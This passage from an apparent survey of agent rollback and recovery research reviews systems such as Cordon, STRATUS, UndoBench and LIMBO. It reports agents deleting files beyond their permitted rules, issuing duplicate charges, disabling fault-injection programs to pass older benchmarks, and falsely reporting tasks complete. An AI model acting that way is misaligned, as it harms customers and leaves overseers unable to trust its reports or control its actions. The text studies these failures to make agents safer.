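Cordon, the staging design, holds such an action back instead of refusing it. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 tasks, and an unprotected agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro caused a harmful effect in all of them. In one, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted far more files than the rules allowed. Rules based on existing defences stopped 14 of these effects in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. However, the tasks cover five kinds of risk that Cordon's own rules address, so the test doesn't show how well it handles risks its designers didn't foresee.

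Chen and colleagues also compared Cordon with Git, the standard version-control system for code, in 15 scripted trials without a language model. Cordon removed every unwanted change, and the task could continue each time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, mainly because it doesn't affect files that Git isn't tracking, and the task could not continue in any trial. Also deleting the untracked files fixed 12 of the 15 trials. In the other three, the agent had changed file permissions that Git doesn't restore. A company that relies on Git to undo an agent's work could easily miss such changes.

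Cordon makes an agent somewhat slower. When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26, including the wait for approval. On tasks without planted risks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further and work out a recovery path before they allow an action. A person first describes, for each tool, which other tool can reverse it and how completely. Each step u of a recovery path π then gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1, and the whole path is only as good as its weakest step:

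φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in π

An exact reversal can score 1. A compensation that loses something, such as a cancellation fee, scores less, and an external effect that nobody can reverse scores 0. POLAR blocks any action whose path scores below 0.8. Suppose the cloud company gives the server change a score of 1 and the refund 0.855. Together they score 0.855, so POLAR allows them. Adding the e-mail to the same sequence would lower the score to 0, so POLAR would block the e-mail.

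Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and task type. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models that had done best without POLAR got worse. In the retail tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges. Many of these may have been legitimate customer requests, which would explain the lower scores.

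It is also unclear whether the recovery paths caused the improvement on airline tasks. A version of POLAR that blocked nearly every change to a booking raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so refusing more often may have been enough. POLAR never ran any of the recovery paths it derived, so the tests don't show whether they would have worked.

### Restoring the files and keeping the lesson

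*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's working folder and conversation to the same earlier point, then adds a note in which the agent explains what went wrong. Without the note, the agent would remember nothing of the failed attempt and might repeat its mistake.

One AgentRewind example involves Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The agent had to repair the library and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. After the repairs, it ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but their contents differed from the originals. An agent that started over recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the wrong command and kept both the repairs and the original files. It also had a note to use another setting.

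Zhuang and colleagues wrote 82 engineering tasks to test this. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it carried on after each failed check, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

They also tested AgentRewind with parts removed. When it restored the conversation but not the files, the agent completed only 43.9% of the 82 tasks, far fewer than the agent that never went back. Without the note, it completed 51.2%. A partial restore can be worse than none, probably because the agent's understanding of its files no longer matches them.

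After each failed attempt in these tests, a checking program showed the agent the first requirement it had missed, but the cloud company's agent had no such help.

Agents also have to decide when to go back and how far. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection, in which a language model reviews the run at intervals and whenever the agent asks for a rollback. If the model finds that the run is failing, it looks for the part where the problem probably began. It then picks the latest checkpoint without the problem, to keep as much good work as possible.

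The agent keeps its memory after the rollback. This memory contains the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, such as which objects it is carrying, because the rollback has just changed that.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require research with tools. Its average success rate was 3 to 7 percentage points higher than that of the next-best method, depending on which of three models they used. With the model DeepSeek-V3, it succeeded on 76.8% of the science tasks. This fell to 70.5% when they removed only the rollback and to 69.4% when they removed only the memory.

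The comparison also included GA-Rollback, a 2025 system that restores earlier states. With two of the three models, it did worse on average than an agent without any special recovery method. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback scored 47.7% and the agent without a recovery method scored 62.9%. GA-Rollback went back about three times per science task, while Rollback-Induced Reflection went back about once. Going back too often may have hurt GA-Rollback's results by wasting steps and discarding good work, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

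For most of these tasks, restoring the environment resets everything that matters. But AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Rollback-Induced Reflection tells the agent not to assume that its earlier progress still holds. That is right for objects in a simulated house, but it could lead an agent to issue a refund again when the first one was never reversed.

### What a prototype can show

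These prototypes show that software can reverse an agent's changes if it has saved the earlier state or has a working compensation. They also show that developers can add such software to existing agents, often with little added time. But they can't show how often a real agent's actions have a working compensation, because the researchers choose the tools and the tasks. For example, cancelling a flight works in a simulated airline because a programmer made it work, but a real airline may charge a fee, refuse the cancellation or fail to answer.

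Most of the tests also measure how many tasks the agent completes, not how much harm the software prevents. Kang and colleagues say this about their own scores. An agent can complete more tasks by retrying them, as in the Mario game, without becoming any safer for a company's customers.

Perera and colleagues designed RAC to start a rollback when a tool reports an error or a check written by the developer finds a problem. All four of the cloud agent's actions succeeded, so only a check that compared them with the customer's needs could have triggered a rollback.

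Research on rollback is still uncommon. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 had a rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 correct an agent's stored facts, others compensate for half-finished tasks, and the rarest kind reverses effects such as payments. Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of one area, not a full census, so the proportion may differ for other kinds of agents. They also note that benchmarks such as τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, check whether an agent took the right action but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

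## Experiments with agents that repair cloud and network systems

Software needs a trigger to start a rollback, and a tool's report of success doesn't provide one. Operators of cloud services already monitor other signals, including how many requests fail, which machines respond and which alerts are active. Researchers have used these signals to build agents that repair a failing system, check whether it has improved, and reverse the repair if it hasn't.

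### Autonomic computing and declared states

The idea of a self-healing system, which detects and repairs its own faults without waiting for a person, is older than today's language models. In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described the company's proposed solution, systems that manage themselves according to goals set by an administrator. Each part of such a system has a manager program that repeatedly monitors it, analyses the data, plans a change and carries it out.

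In one example, an accounting system installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system immediately returns to its old version. It then uses log files and a map of how the modules depend on each other to work out which one caused the errors, and sends a report to a software developer.

Kephart and Chess also warned that self-management would make any mistake in the goals more damaging. If the cloud company asks only for a lower bill, a self-managing system could take servers away from every customer and still pass a test of whether the bill fell.

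Kubernetes, which many companies use to run services on clusters (groups of machines), applies a narrower version of this loop called reconciliation. An administrator declares a desired state, such as six running copies of a program, and software components called controllers repeatedly compare the actual state with it and correct the difference. The *Controllers* page of the Kubernetes documentation compares this to a thermostat that switches the heating on or off to bring a room to the chosen temperature.

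Suppose the cloud company's customer has six copies of a program running under Kubernetes. If an agent shuts down four of them directly, a controller starts four new ones. But if the agent changes the declared number from six to two, the controller shuts down four copies and keeps two running until somebody changes the declaration. Reconciliation corrects differences from the declared state, but it also enforces any mistakes in that state.

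Those mistakes are easier to reverse than a long series of commands. To undo ten commands, an operator needs a way to reverse each one and has to do so in the right order. With a declared state, the operator restores the earlier declaration and the controllers work out the steps. Kubernetes keeps earlier revisions of a deployment, which is the declaration for one application. *kubectl rollout history* lists them, and *kubectl rollout undo* restores the previous revision or an older one that the operator chooses. A copy of the actual state would be less useful, since a cluster changes constantly and may never become stable.

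The declaration doesn't include everything a company may want to restore. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, these declarations usually describe programs that don't maintain their own state. If a faulty version of a program deletes rows from a database, returning to the previous version stops further deletions but doesn't restore the rows.

### How STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a group of AI agents that repair applications running on Kubernetes without human approval. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, a mitigation agent attempts the repair, and an undo agent reverses attempts that fail. Ordinary software decides which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can read the system's state but can't change it.

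STRATUS is designed around a severity score µ for each state s of the system:

µ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about things like response time), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. If the whole system is down, its severity is infinite.

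The design treats each attempted repair as a transaction:

1. The mitigation agent records the current state as a checkpoint.
2. It runs a planned sequence of at most 20 commands.
3. It compares the new severity with the severity at the checkpoint.
4. If the system is running and severity has not risen, the agent commits the repair. Otherwise the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues chose the limit of 20 after trying several values. Success rates stopped improving much beyond 15 steps.

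In one STRATUS example, a system has a severity of 15, and the mitigation agent tries to repair it by changing the image, the packaged program from which Kubernetes starts each copy of a service. The agent stops all copies, switches to a different image and starts three new copies. If the new image works, severity rises to 22 during the change and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the repair. If the image is bad, severity rises to 24 and then to 30. Because 30 is higher than the original 15, the undo agent reverses the changes and severity returns to 15. STRATUS compares severity only at the end because many good repairs make things worse for a while, and stopping at the first increase would have prevented the successful repair too.

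To reverse its changes, STRATUS keeps a stack, a list from which software always removes the newest entry first. Each entry contains a command, the type of object it affected and a saved state of that object. Suppose the agent deletes a pod (a running copy of a program) and then changes a deployment called "geo" twice. The stack then holds three entries:

| Order added | Command | Saved state |
|---|---|---|
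| 1 | Delete a pod | The pod before deletion |
| 2 | Change geo | State 1, before the first change |
| 3 | Change geo again | State 2, before the second change |

The undo agent starts with entry 3 and returns geo to State 2, then uses entry 2 to return it to State 1, and finally restores the pod. In the opposite order, geo would end up in State 2, with the first change still in place. For each object on the stack, the undo agent restores the recorded state without making any judgments of its own, and Kubernetes carries out the necessary steps. The agent doesn't touch other objects, so other people's changes to them survive.

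The stack works only if every command can be reversed. STRATUS therefore blocks some destructive commands, such as deleting a namespace (a whole section of a cluster). It makes others recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

### What the proof guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never rises above its starting value, b, in any state that is visible between transactions. They use induction, which means showing that the claim is true at the start and that no later step can make it false:

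- At the start, severity is b by definition.
- Reading the system doesn't change it, so severity stays the same.
- After a committed transaction, severity is no higher than it was before, and it was at most b before.
- After an aborted transaction, the system is back in its previous state, where severity was at most b.

The paper assumes that only one agent can change the system at a time, that undo restores the checkpoint exactly, and that no transaction has more than 20 commands. The inequality doesn't depend on the exact limit, but the limit keeps a failing repair from continuing for long before STRATUS evaluates it.

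"Visible" here means visible to the other agents in STRATUS. In the bad-image example, visible severity stays at 15 throughout, but customers who use the service while actual severity is at 24 or 30 will notice. The proof also assumes that only STRATUS can change the system. If a second disk fails during a repair, or an engineer or another agent is working on the same cluster, severity can rise whatever STRATUS does.

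Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes to an application's own data and its interactions with outside systems are hard to undo exactly. The severity score may also miss these changes. If the cloud company's agent refunds $200 and sends an e-mail, no alert goes off and no machine becomes unhealthy, so a rule based on this score would keep both actions. Because the score is a sum, several small improvements can also outweigh a serious problem. For example, a repair that clears five minor alerts but breaks one customer's service could lower the total.

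### How much undo helped

Before STRATUS decides that it has finished, it checks whether the original alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether the system's components are healthy. In one test, a service was running the wrong program file. All its pods looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS continued working, found the wrong file and replaced it. All 120 test requests then succeeded.

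The main experiment used AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which agents work on live test applications with deliberately introduced faults. It has 13 problems that require a repair. Chen and colleagues ran STRATUS with the model GPT-4o, then removed parts of its recovery method:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo after a failed attempt, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
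| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying from wherever the last attempt ended solved only one more problem than not retrying. Returning to the starting state before each retry solved another six. The best competing agent, which had no undo, solved 46.2% of the problems with the same model.

A log of one run shows how a failed attempt can obstruct the next. A hotel-booking application had lost its storage classes, the settings that specify how Kubernetes should provide disk space, so its databases could not start. The agent worked out that a storage class was missing, but created one for Amazon's cloud, the wrong type for this cluster. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change the type of an existing storage class, so trying to overwrite it would have produced an error. The undo agent deleted this storage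 class. On the second attempt, the agent created one of the right type and went on to solve the problem.

That wrong storage class may not have raised severity, in which case the rule in the proof would not have reversed it. In the experiments, STRATUS followed a stricter policy and returned to the starting state after every unsuccessful attempt. The results therefore support undoing every failed repair, not only those that make the system measurably worse.

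There were only 13 problems, so each one changes the success rate by almost eight percentage points. The results also depended on the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. STRATUS solved 69.2% of the problems at a temperature of zero, but between 33.3% and 56.4% at four higher settings. Even so, a difference of six problems between versions that differ only in undo is better evidence about the effect of undo than a comparison between two unrelated agents.

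Undo made no difference on a second benchmark, ITBench. STRATUS solved nine of its 18 repair problems with undo and nine without it. When limited to a single attempt, it solved 11.1%. Chen and colleagues explain that eight of the problems could be solved by a restart, because the software that introduced the faults did not recognise a pod after it had restarted. They caution that restarting might not work in real systems, especially when the cause is a wrong setting or defective hardware.

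The agent also made mistakes on ITBench that were easy to correct without undo. For example, it chose an image that didn't exist, noticed the error on its next attempt and picked another. Undo seems to matter most when a failed repair leaves something behind that the agent doesn't notice or can't overwrite. ITBench mainly checks whether alerts have cleared, so it would also miss a harmful change that triggers no alert.

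### Newer models and harder failures

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the success rates above are now mainly of historical interest. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested newer models on 90 problems, including 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench. They compared STRATUS with two general programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each combination of agent and model three times per problem. In half of the tests they added noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the main fault, such as an unimportant pod restarting. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent repaired the failure:

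| Agent and model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since appeared, but the table still shows how much the choice of model affects repair. Without noise, STRATUS repaired almost twice as many failures with Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5.

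Clark and colleagues attribute the top result, 78.5%, to undo and retry. Their other data make this plausible: without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts when its first diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, and it still repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. But Claude Code came within three percentage points using the same model. The two agents also differ in their tools and in how they process monitoring data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undo, whereas the AIOpsLab experiment did.

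Noise removed STRATUS's advantage. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes, and STRATUS often ran out of time when there were unrelated disturbances to investigate. With noise, it made only 1.6 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis, and it repaired 44.3% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. Undo lets an agent try again safely, but this doesn't help if there is no time for another attempt. Noise could also make the severity rule give the wrong result, because a good repair can look harmful if an unrelated pod crashes just before the final measurement. Clark and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

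SREGym also includes failures that restoring an earlier configuration can't fix by itself. In one problem, a service waits only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retries up to 30 times. A brief slowdown causes thousands of requests to time out and repeat, and the repeated requests keep the system overloaded after the slowdown ends, which engineers call a metastable failure. Correcting the retry setting doesn't clear the overload, and the agents that succeeded also restarted the affected services. No agent identified both the bad setting and the shortage of computing resources that had made the system vulnerable.

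In another problem, a faulty disk returned occasional read errors. Across nine runs without noise, no agent's diagnosis mentioned a possible hardware fault. The agents blamed the application, its users or dropped connections. Reversing a configuration change would not have repaired the disk.

Clark and colleagues built SREGym to prevent the kind of shortcut that worked on ITBench. In older benchmarks, an agent can sometimes find and disable the program that introduces the fault. SREGym hides that program and checks the live system after the repair, including whether users' requests succeed. This makes its scores more credible, although the applications and their users are still simulated. Companies already sell repair agents for real services, where nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

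### Limiting an agent to recoverable commands

STRATUS lets a model propose a wide range of commands and blocks the ones it recognises as dangerous. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) instead allows only seven kinds of action. Microreboot is an older technique that restarts only the failing part of a system. Microrebooting has become riskier as companies split their software into many small services that call each other. In records from Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177.

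Each permitted action comes with a way to recover from it:

| Action | How to recover |
|---|---|
| Restart a service | Repeat the restart |
| Divert traffic away from a service | Restore the traffic |
| Restore traffic to a service | Divert it again |
| Cut off an unstable service that others depend on | Reset the connection to its default |
| Limit the number of requests | Remove the limit |
| Add or remove copies of a service | Make the opposite change |
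| Return to an earlier configuration | Put back the configuration it replaced |

The last row shows that a rollback can itself be a mistake and needs its own reversal.

A language model selects the actions, and a small conventional program checks and executes them. The program rejects any action that affects a service outside the group involved in the failure or conflicts with another repair in progress. It logs each step so that it can finish or reverse the repair after a crash. If a compensating action fails, the program alerts a person. The program blocks payments and messages to users by default because it treats them as irreversible.

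Bindschaedler tested this design with GPT-4 agents. An action counted as harmful if response times or error rates became more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds, compared with the minute before the agent first acted. The live tests in this table used a demonstration social network with ten services:

| Agent | Harm in simulation (100 incidents each) | Harm in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted commands | 77% | 27 of 30 incidents |
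| Seven permitted actions | 24% | 0 of 30 |
| Seven permitted actions and a reviewing agent | 4% | 0 of 50 |

The difference between 27 and zero is too large to be chance, but zero harm in 50 incidents is still compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The simulation used worst-case assumptions about how failures spread through much larger systems. There, the seven actions alone still caused harm in 24% of incidents, because a reversible action can do damage before it is reversed.

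The experiment also tests prevention more than rollback. The restricted agents avoided harm because they couldn't issue the most dangerous commands, so the results don't show how well the reversals work after something has gone wrong. The design depends on knowing which services call each other, which it infers from records of past requests. When the system kept only half of those records, it identified only 46% of the connections. With connections missing, it might restart too few services or fail to protect one that others rely on.

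The safer design made some repairs slower. For services that Kubernetes could restart in about 10 seconds, the agent took about 23 seconds, because the models needed 13 seconds to diagnose the problem and agree on a plan. For services that receive requests directly from outside, the two methods took almost the same time, 73 and 75 seconds. Bindschaedler presents the design mainly as a safety measure and suggests that smaller models could reduce the delay.

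### A pilot with network changes

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) compared interfaces that give an agent different amounts of freedom, using one model to make the same changes to an emulated network through each. With a raw shell, the agent typed commands on individual devices and had no built-in rollback. With a transactional interface, it described the service it wanted, and conventional software configured all the devices, tested the result and reversed the changes if the test failed.

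In the main task, a customer had 25 sites on the network, and the agent had to add two sites, move two and remove one. With the raw shell, it failed all six attempts, each time setting up about 85% of the required connections before running out of its 40 permitted steps. With the transactional interface, it succeeded in all six attempts, using three steps and about one ninth as many tokens.

The gap remained when Bracciale and colleagues dropped data packets and disconnected some devices during a simpler task, setting up a new service. The agent failed in all four attempts with the shell and succeeded in all four with the transactional interface. It succeeded in two of four attempts with an intermediate interface, which limited the available commands and let the agent restore a saved copy of each device's configuration.

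The pilot can't show how much of the improvement came from rollback, because the samples are very small and the interfaces differed in several ways. The transactional interface gave the agent a simpler task, applied changes as a unit and could reverse them. Both interfaces sent commands over a separate channel that the faults did not affect, but with the shell, the agent had to inspect the damaged network to decide what to type next.

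No attempt damaged another customer's service, whichever interface the agent used. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents, which gave up without corrupting anything, and partly to the network, which kept customers' traffic in separate routing tables. An agent that changed a shared firewall might do more harm. The pilot also left out an interface based on reconciliation, in which the agent would edit a description of the network's intended state and a controller would apply it, as in Kubernetes.

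## Tests of recovery when an action fails or goes unconfirmed

In the network pilot, the faults did not affect the channel that carried the agent's commands, so the agent could always see what a command had done. An agent that calls services over the internet can't count on that. After the timeout in UndoBench's $1,200 subscription renewal, for example, the agent can't tell which of three things happened:

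| What happened | Safe response |
|---|---|
| The request never reached the service | Send it again |
| The service charged the customer, but its reply never arrived | Don't charge again |
| The service is still processing the request | Wait, or repeat the request with the same idempotency key |

In the second case, the acknowledgement is lost, so the agent can't tell whether its request arrived. An agent renewing a subscription can avoid double charges by always assuming the payment succeeded, but the subscription will lapse if the request never arrived. To test how agents handle this, researchers build simulated services, break the connection at a chosen moment and count the actions the services carried out.

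### The same task with and without a fault

UndoBench contains 36 workflows from eight areas of business software, such as payments, databases and messaging. Each test is a pair of runs with the same starting conditions. One run proceeds normally, and in the other the benchmark interrupts a call. This separates agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task anyway. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds in pair i without the fault, and Fᵢ be 1 if it succeeds with the fault. Otherwise each is 0. The recovery rate is then

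Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ,

the share of tasks the agent could otherwise do that it also completed despite the fault.

One program checks the final state of the services, and another checks a log of every change they made. The log is necessary because a subscription is active whether the customer was charged once or twice, so checking only its status would miss a duplicate charge.

The main study tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 of the workflows, with lost acknowledgements as the only fault. Over 2,880 pairs, the agents succeeded 83.54% of the time when there was no fault. They recovered in 46.72% of the pairs where they had shown they could do the task. Under plain retry, which sends a failed call again up to three times, 53.33% of trials produced a duplicate.

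Idempotency keys raised the average recovery rate only from 42.77% to 53.49%, but this average includes services on which keys did nothing. Only three of the 12 workflows used an endpoint (an address that accepts one kind of request) that recognised keys. In those three, agents with keys recovered every time and caused no duplicates. Recovery rose from 40% to 100% for the subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. The third endpoint, for notifications, had no duplicates under plain retry either.

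Three other workflows were safe without keys. For example, Git rejects a duplicate release tag. The remaining six endpoints ignored the keys. On five of them, every trial with a key still produced a duplicate, as did 45% of trials on the sixth. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which services the researchers included, and with only 12 workflows the improvement was not statistically significant.

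Sah and colleagues also tested a restricted version of their own system, EvoUndo, which keeps a journal of the changes an agent requests. Without the ability to query the services or any prepared compensations, this version recovered in 43.89% of cases, about the same as plain retry, because a journal of requests doesn't show which ones a service carried out. In a small scripted trial on two workflows, EvoUndo queried the service first and avoided the duplicate in all 40 cases.

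### Newer models and universal keys

The two Llama models are far weaker than current ones, so Sah and colleagues repeated the study with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2:

| Measure | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a fault | 80.69% | 77.71% |
| Recovery with plain retry | 21.08% | 21.89% |
| Trials with duplicates under plain retry | 65.62% | 51.25% |
| Recovery with keys | 33.33% | 33.07% |

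The newer models did not recover better than the small ones. Plain retry repeats the call after any error, so a model's ability to reason about the timeout may hardly matter.

Changing the services made a much larger difference. When all 12 workflows had endpoints that recognised keys, the same two models recovered in 97.24% of cases and caused no duplicates. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model's provider returned an empty or invalid response before the agent called any tool.

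### Faults before, during and after a change

Sah and colleagues then moved the fault to different points in four workflows with several steps, again using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The table gives the recovery rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
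| EvoUndo, restricted version | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check first, then retry if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If a failure occurs before the change is made, a retry is harmless and the recovery method makes little difference. If it occurs after the change, the agent needs to find out that the change succeeded. If it occurs during the change, the system is left in a half-finished state that neither a retry nor an idempotency key for a single call can repair.

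Checking first solved only one of the four workflows with a fault during the change. In the successful case, an agent was replacing a cloud service with a new version, and the fault occurred after the new version had started but before customers' traffic had moved to it. The check found the new version running, so the agent skipped starting it and moved the traffic. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command left a lock file that made Git reject the next command. In a storage workflow, the check couldn't detect a partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded it again.

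Rollback and compensation should help most with half-finished changes, but UndoBench did not test either across its workflows. Nobody can take a snapshot of an outside payment service, and the agents had no prepared compensating actions. UndoBench's results therefore show how safely agents continue after a fault rather than how well they undo changes.

### When the agent can check for itself

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) gave agents more freedom to decide what to do after a fault. Its benchmark, LIMBO, has six simulated services, and agents can look up earlier actions, wait, or ask a simulated human operator. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models and several kinds of fault. Some episodes differed only in whether the service had carried out the request before the timeout, so an agent could not do well by always retrying or never retrying.

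In LIMBO, the six strongest models produced a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes with a lost acknowledgement, and they usually looked for the original action before repeating it. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of these episodes. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the six strongest, caused duplicates in most UndoBench trials under plain retry. It probably did better in LIMBO because it could check first. When Li added software that automatically retried failed calls, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The software sent the second request before the model learned of the problem.

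Every LIMBO task ended with a request to perform each action exactly once, which also helped prevent duplicates. When Li removed the request for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that an agent could resolve by checking.

Checking fails when the original request is still in progress. In episodes that tested this, the service carried out the request 90 seconds after the agent sent it. An agent that checked too early found nothing and sent the request again, and the service carried out both. The six strong models caused duplicates in 56% of these episodes and in 74% of episodes in which the network delivered one request twice. In the double-delivery episodes, the agent received an ordinary confirmation and had no reason to suspect a problem.

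Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests unless the agent knows how late they can be. Suppose an agent always completes its task within time T of a timeout if the original request has vanished. To do so, it must send the request again. Now suppose the request has not vanished, but the service will carry it out after a delay δ. Let λ be the time before a completed action becomes visible to a check. If

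δ > T + λ,

the agent sees exactly the same evidence in both cases until it retries. It therefore retries in both, and in the second case the action happens twice.

If the maximum delay is known, the agent can wait that long before checking. With the fixed 90-second delay, software that waited 120 seconds before checking achieved exactly-once success in 99% of episodes. Li then varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours. Waiting up to an hour reduced the success rate to 84%, and the average episode took 50 minutes. With keys available on every service and software to attach them, the success rate was 94% and the average episode took 1.5 minutes.

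An agent that uses keys doesn't need to know the delay, because the service can recognise the late request and the retry as the same action. In LIMBO's ordinary setup, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted keys. When every service did, the agents used them in 98% of episodes with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

Agents in LIMBO rarely generated a new key for a retry, the mistake behind the duplicated bank transfers. After late requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none caused a duplicate. In 56 retries the first request had carried no key, and 68% of these caused duplicates. Only two retries used a new key, and both caused duplicates. These agents still had their first attempt in context, unlike an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint.

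Agents can do worse with an unreliable check than with no check at all. When they had no way to look up an action, the strong models usually asked the operator, and they caused duplicates in 13% of episodes. For actions without keys that they could look up, the rate was around 30%, because they trusted a search that could not yet show the late request. The simulated operator always knew whether the action had gone through, which a real operator may not.

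The agents' final reports were also misleading. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A company that relied on these reports would learn of a double charge only when the customer complained.

Counting duplicates misses retries that were unjustified but happened to do no harm. *RetryBench* (2026) counts those as mistakes too.

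### Finding out what happened after a crash

An idempotency key can prevent a duplicate action without showing whether the first request succeeded. Xu (2026) tested this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by crashing the software that runs an agent's actions. The full design kept a durable record of each action, used keys, and checked with the service after a crash to see whether the action had taken effect. It produced no repeated effects in 200 trials, whereas each of three simpler designs produced 117.

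Xu then removed only the query to the service. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials that crashed after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. For the $1,200 renewal, the company would know that it hadn't charged the customer twice, but not whether it had charged the customer at all.

The full design was also slow, handling about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It would not mark an action complete without saved evidence, so when Xu caused evidence writes to fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. The tests ran on single machines with a simulated service, so the slowdown could be quite different in a company's own systems.

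### Mistakes that no error message reveals

A timeout is a sign that something may be wrong, but agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard often make mistakes without any such warning. For *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents instead of inserting errors. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, continued anyway, and falsely reported success at step 43.

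The researchers identified the first decisive error in each run and restored the computer to a point between 0 and 25 steps after it, which gave 2,250 test states. Each agent then resumed its own failed runs without a warning. No agent noticed the error in more than 44.0% of cases from any starting point. None completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each.

GPT 5.5, which scored that 25.5%, completed 85.0% of a related set of tasks when it started afresh. The gap probably overstates the effect of the error, because the recovery tasks were longer and included only runs the agent had already failed. Even so, the low awareness figures are a serious problem for any recovery method that the agent must request.

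Agents completed the task only slightly more often when they noticed the error (15.6% of runs) than when they didn't (12.2%). Some identified a wrong value but left it in place, and others corrected it without repairing later work that depended on it. The first clear sign of an error appeared a median of 17 steps after the error itself, so there was often a lot of later work to repair.

Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 runs that began with a mistake and ended in success, which raised its awareness rate from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training it on a similar amount of data from runs without mistakes raised the rate only to 23.6%. The model trained on recoveries still completed just 4.7% of its own failed tasks when it resumed immediately after the error, and none when it resumed 20 or more steps later.

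### Returning to an earlier screen

An agent in CUA-Recovery could repair its mistake in any way. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether screen-operating agents can do something closer to a rollback, using only the mouse and keyboard. They stopped a successful run partway and had a model deliberately take one or more wrong actions. The agent then had to return to the state before those actions.

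The researchers counted a recovery as successful only if the screen matched and replaying the remaining actions from the original successful run still completed the task. They required the replay because a hidden settings file could have changed even when the screen matched. To make this test reliable, they used only runs that had succeeded in three consecutive replays.

Agents rarely tried to restore an earlier state without being told to. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to return to a particular state raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. This suggests that some agents can restore an earlier state but don't do so during ordinary work.

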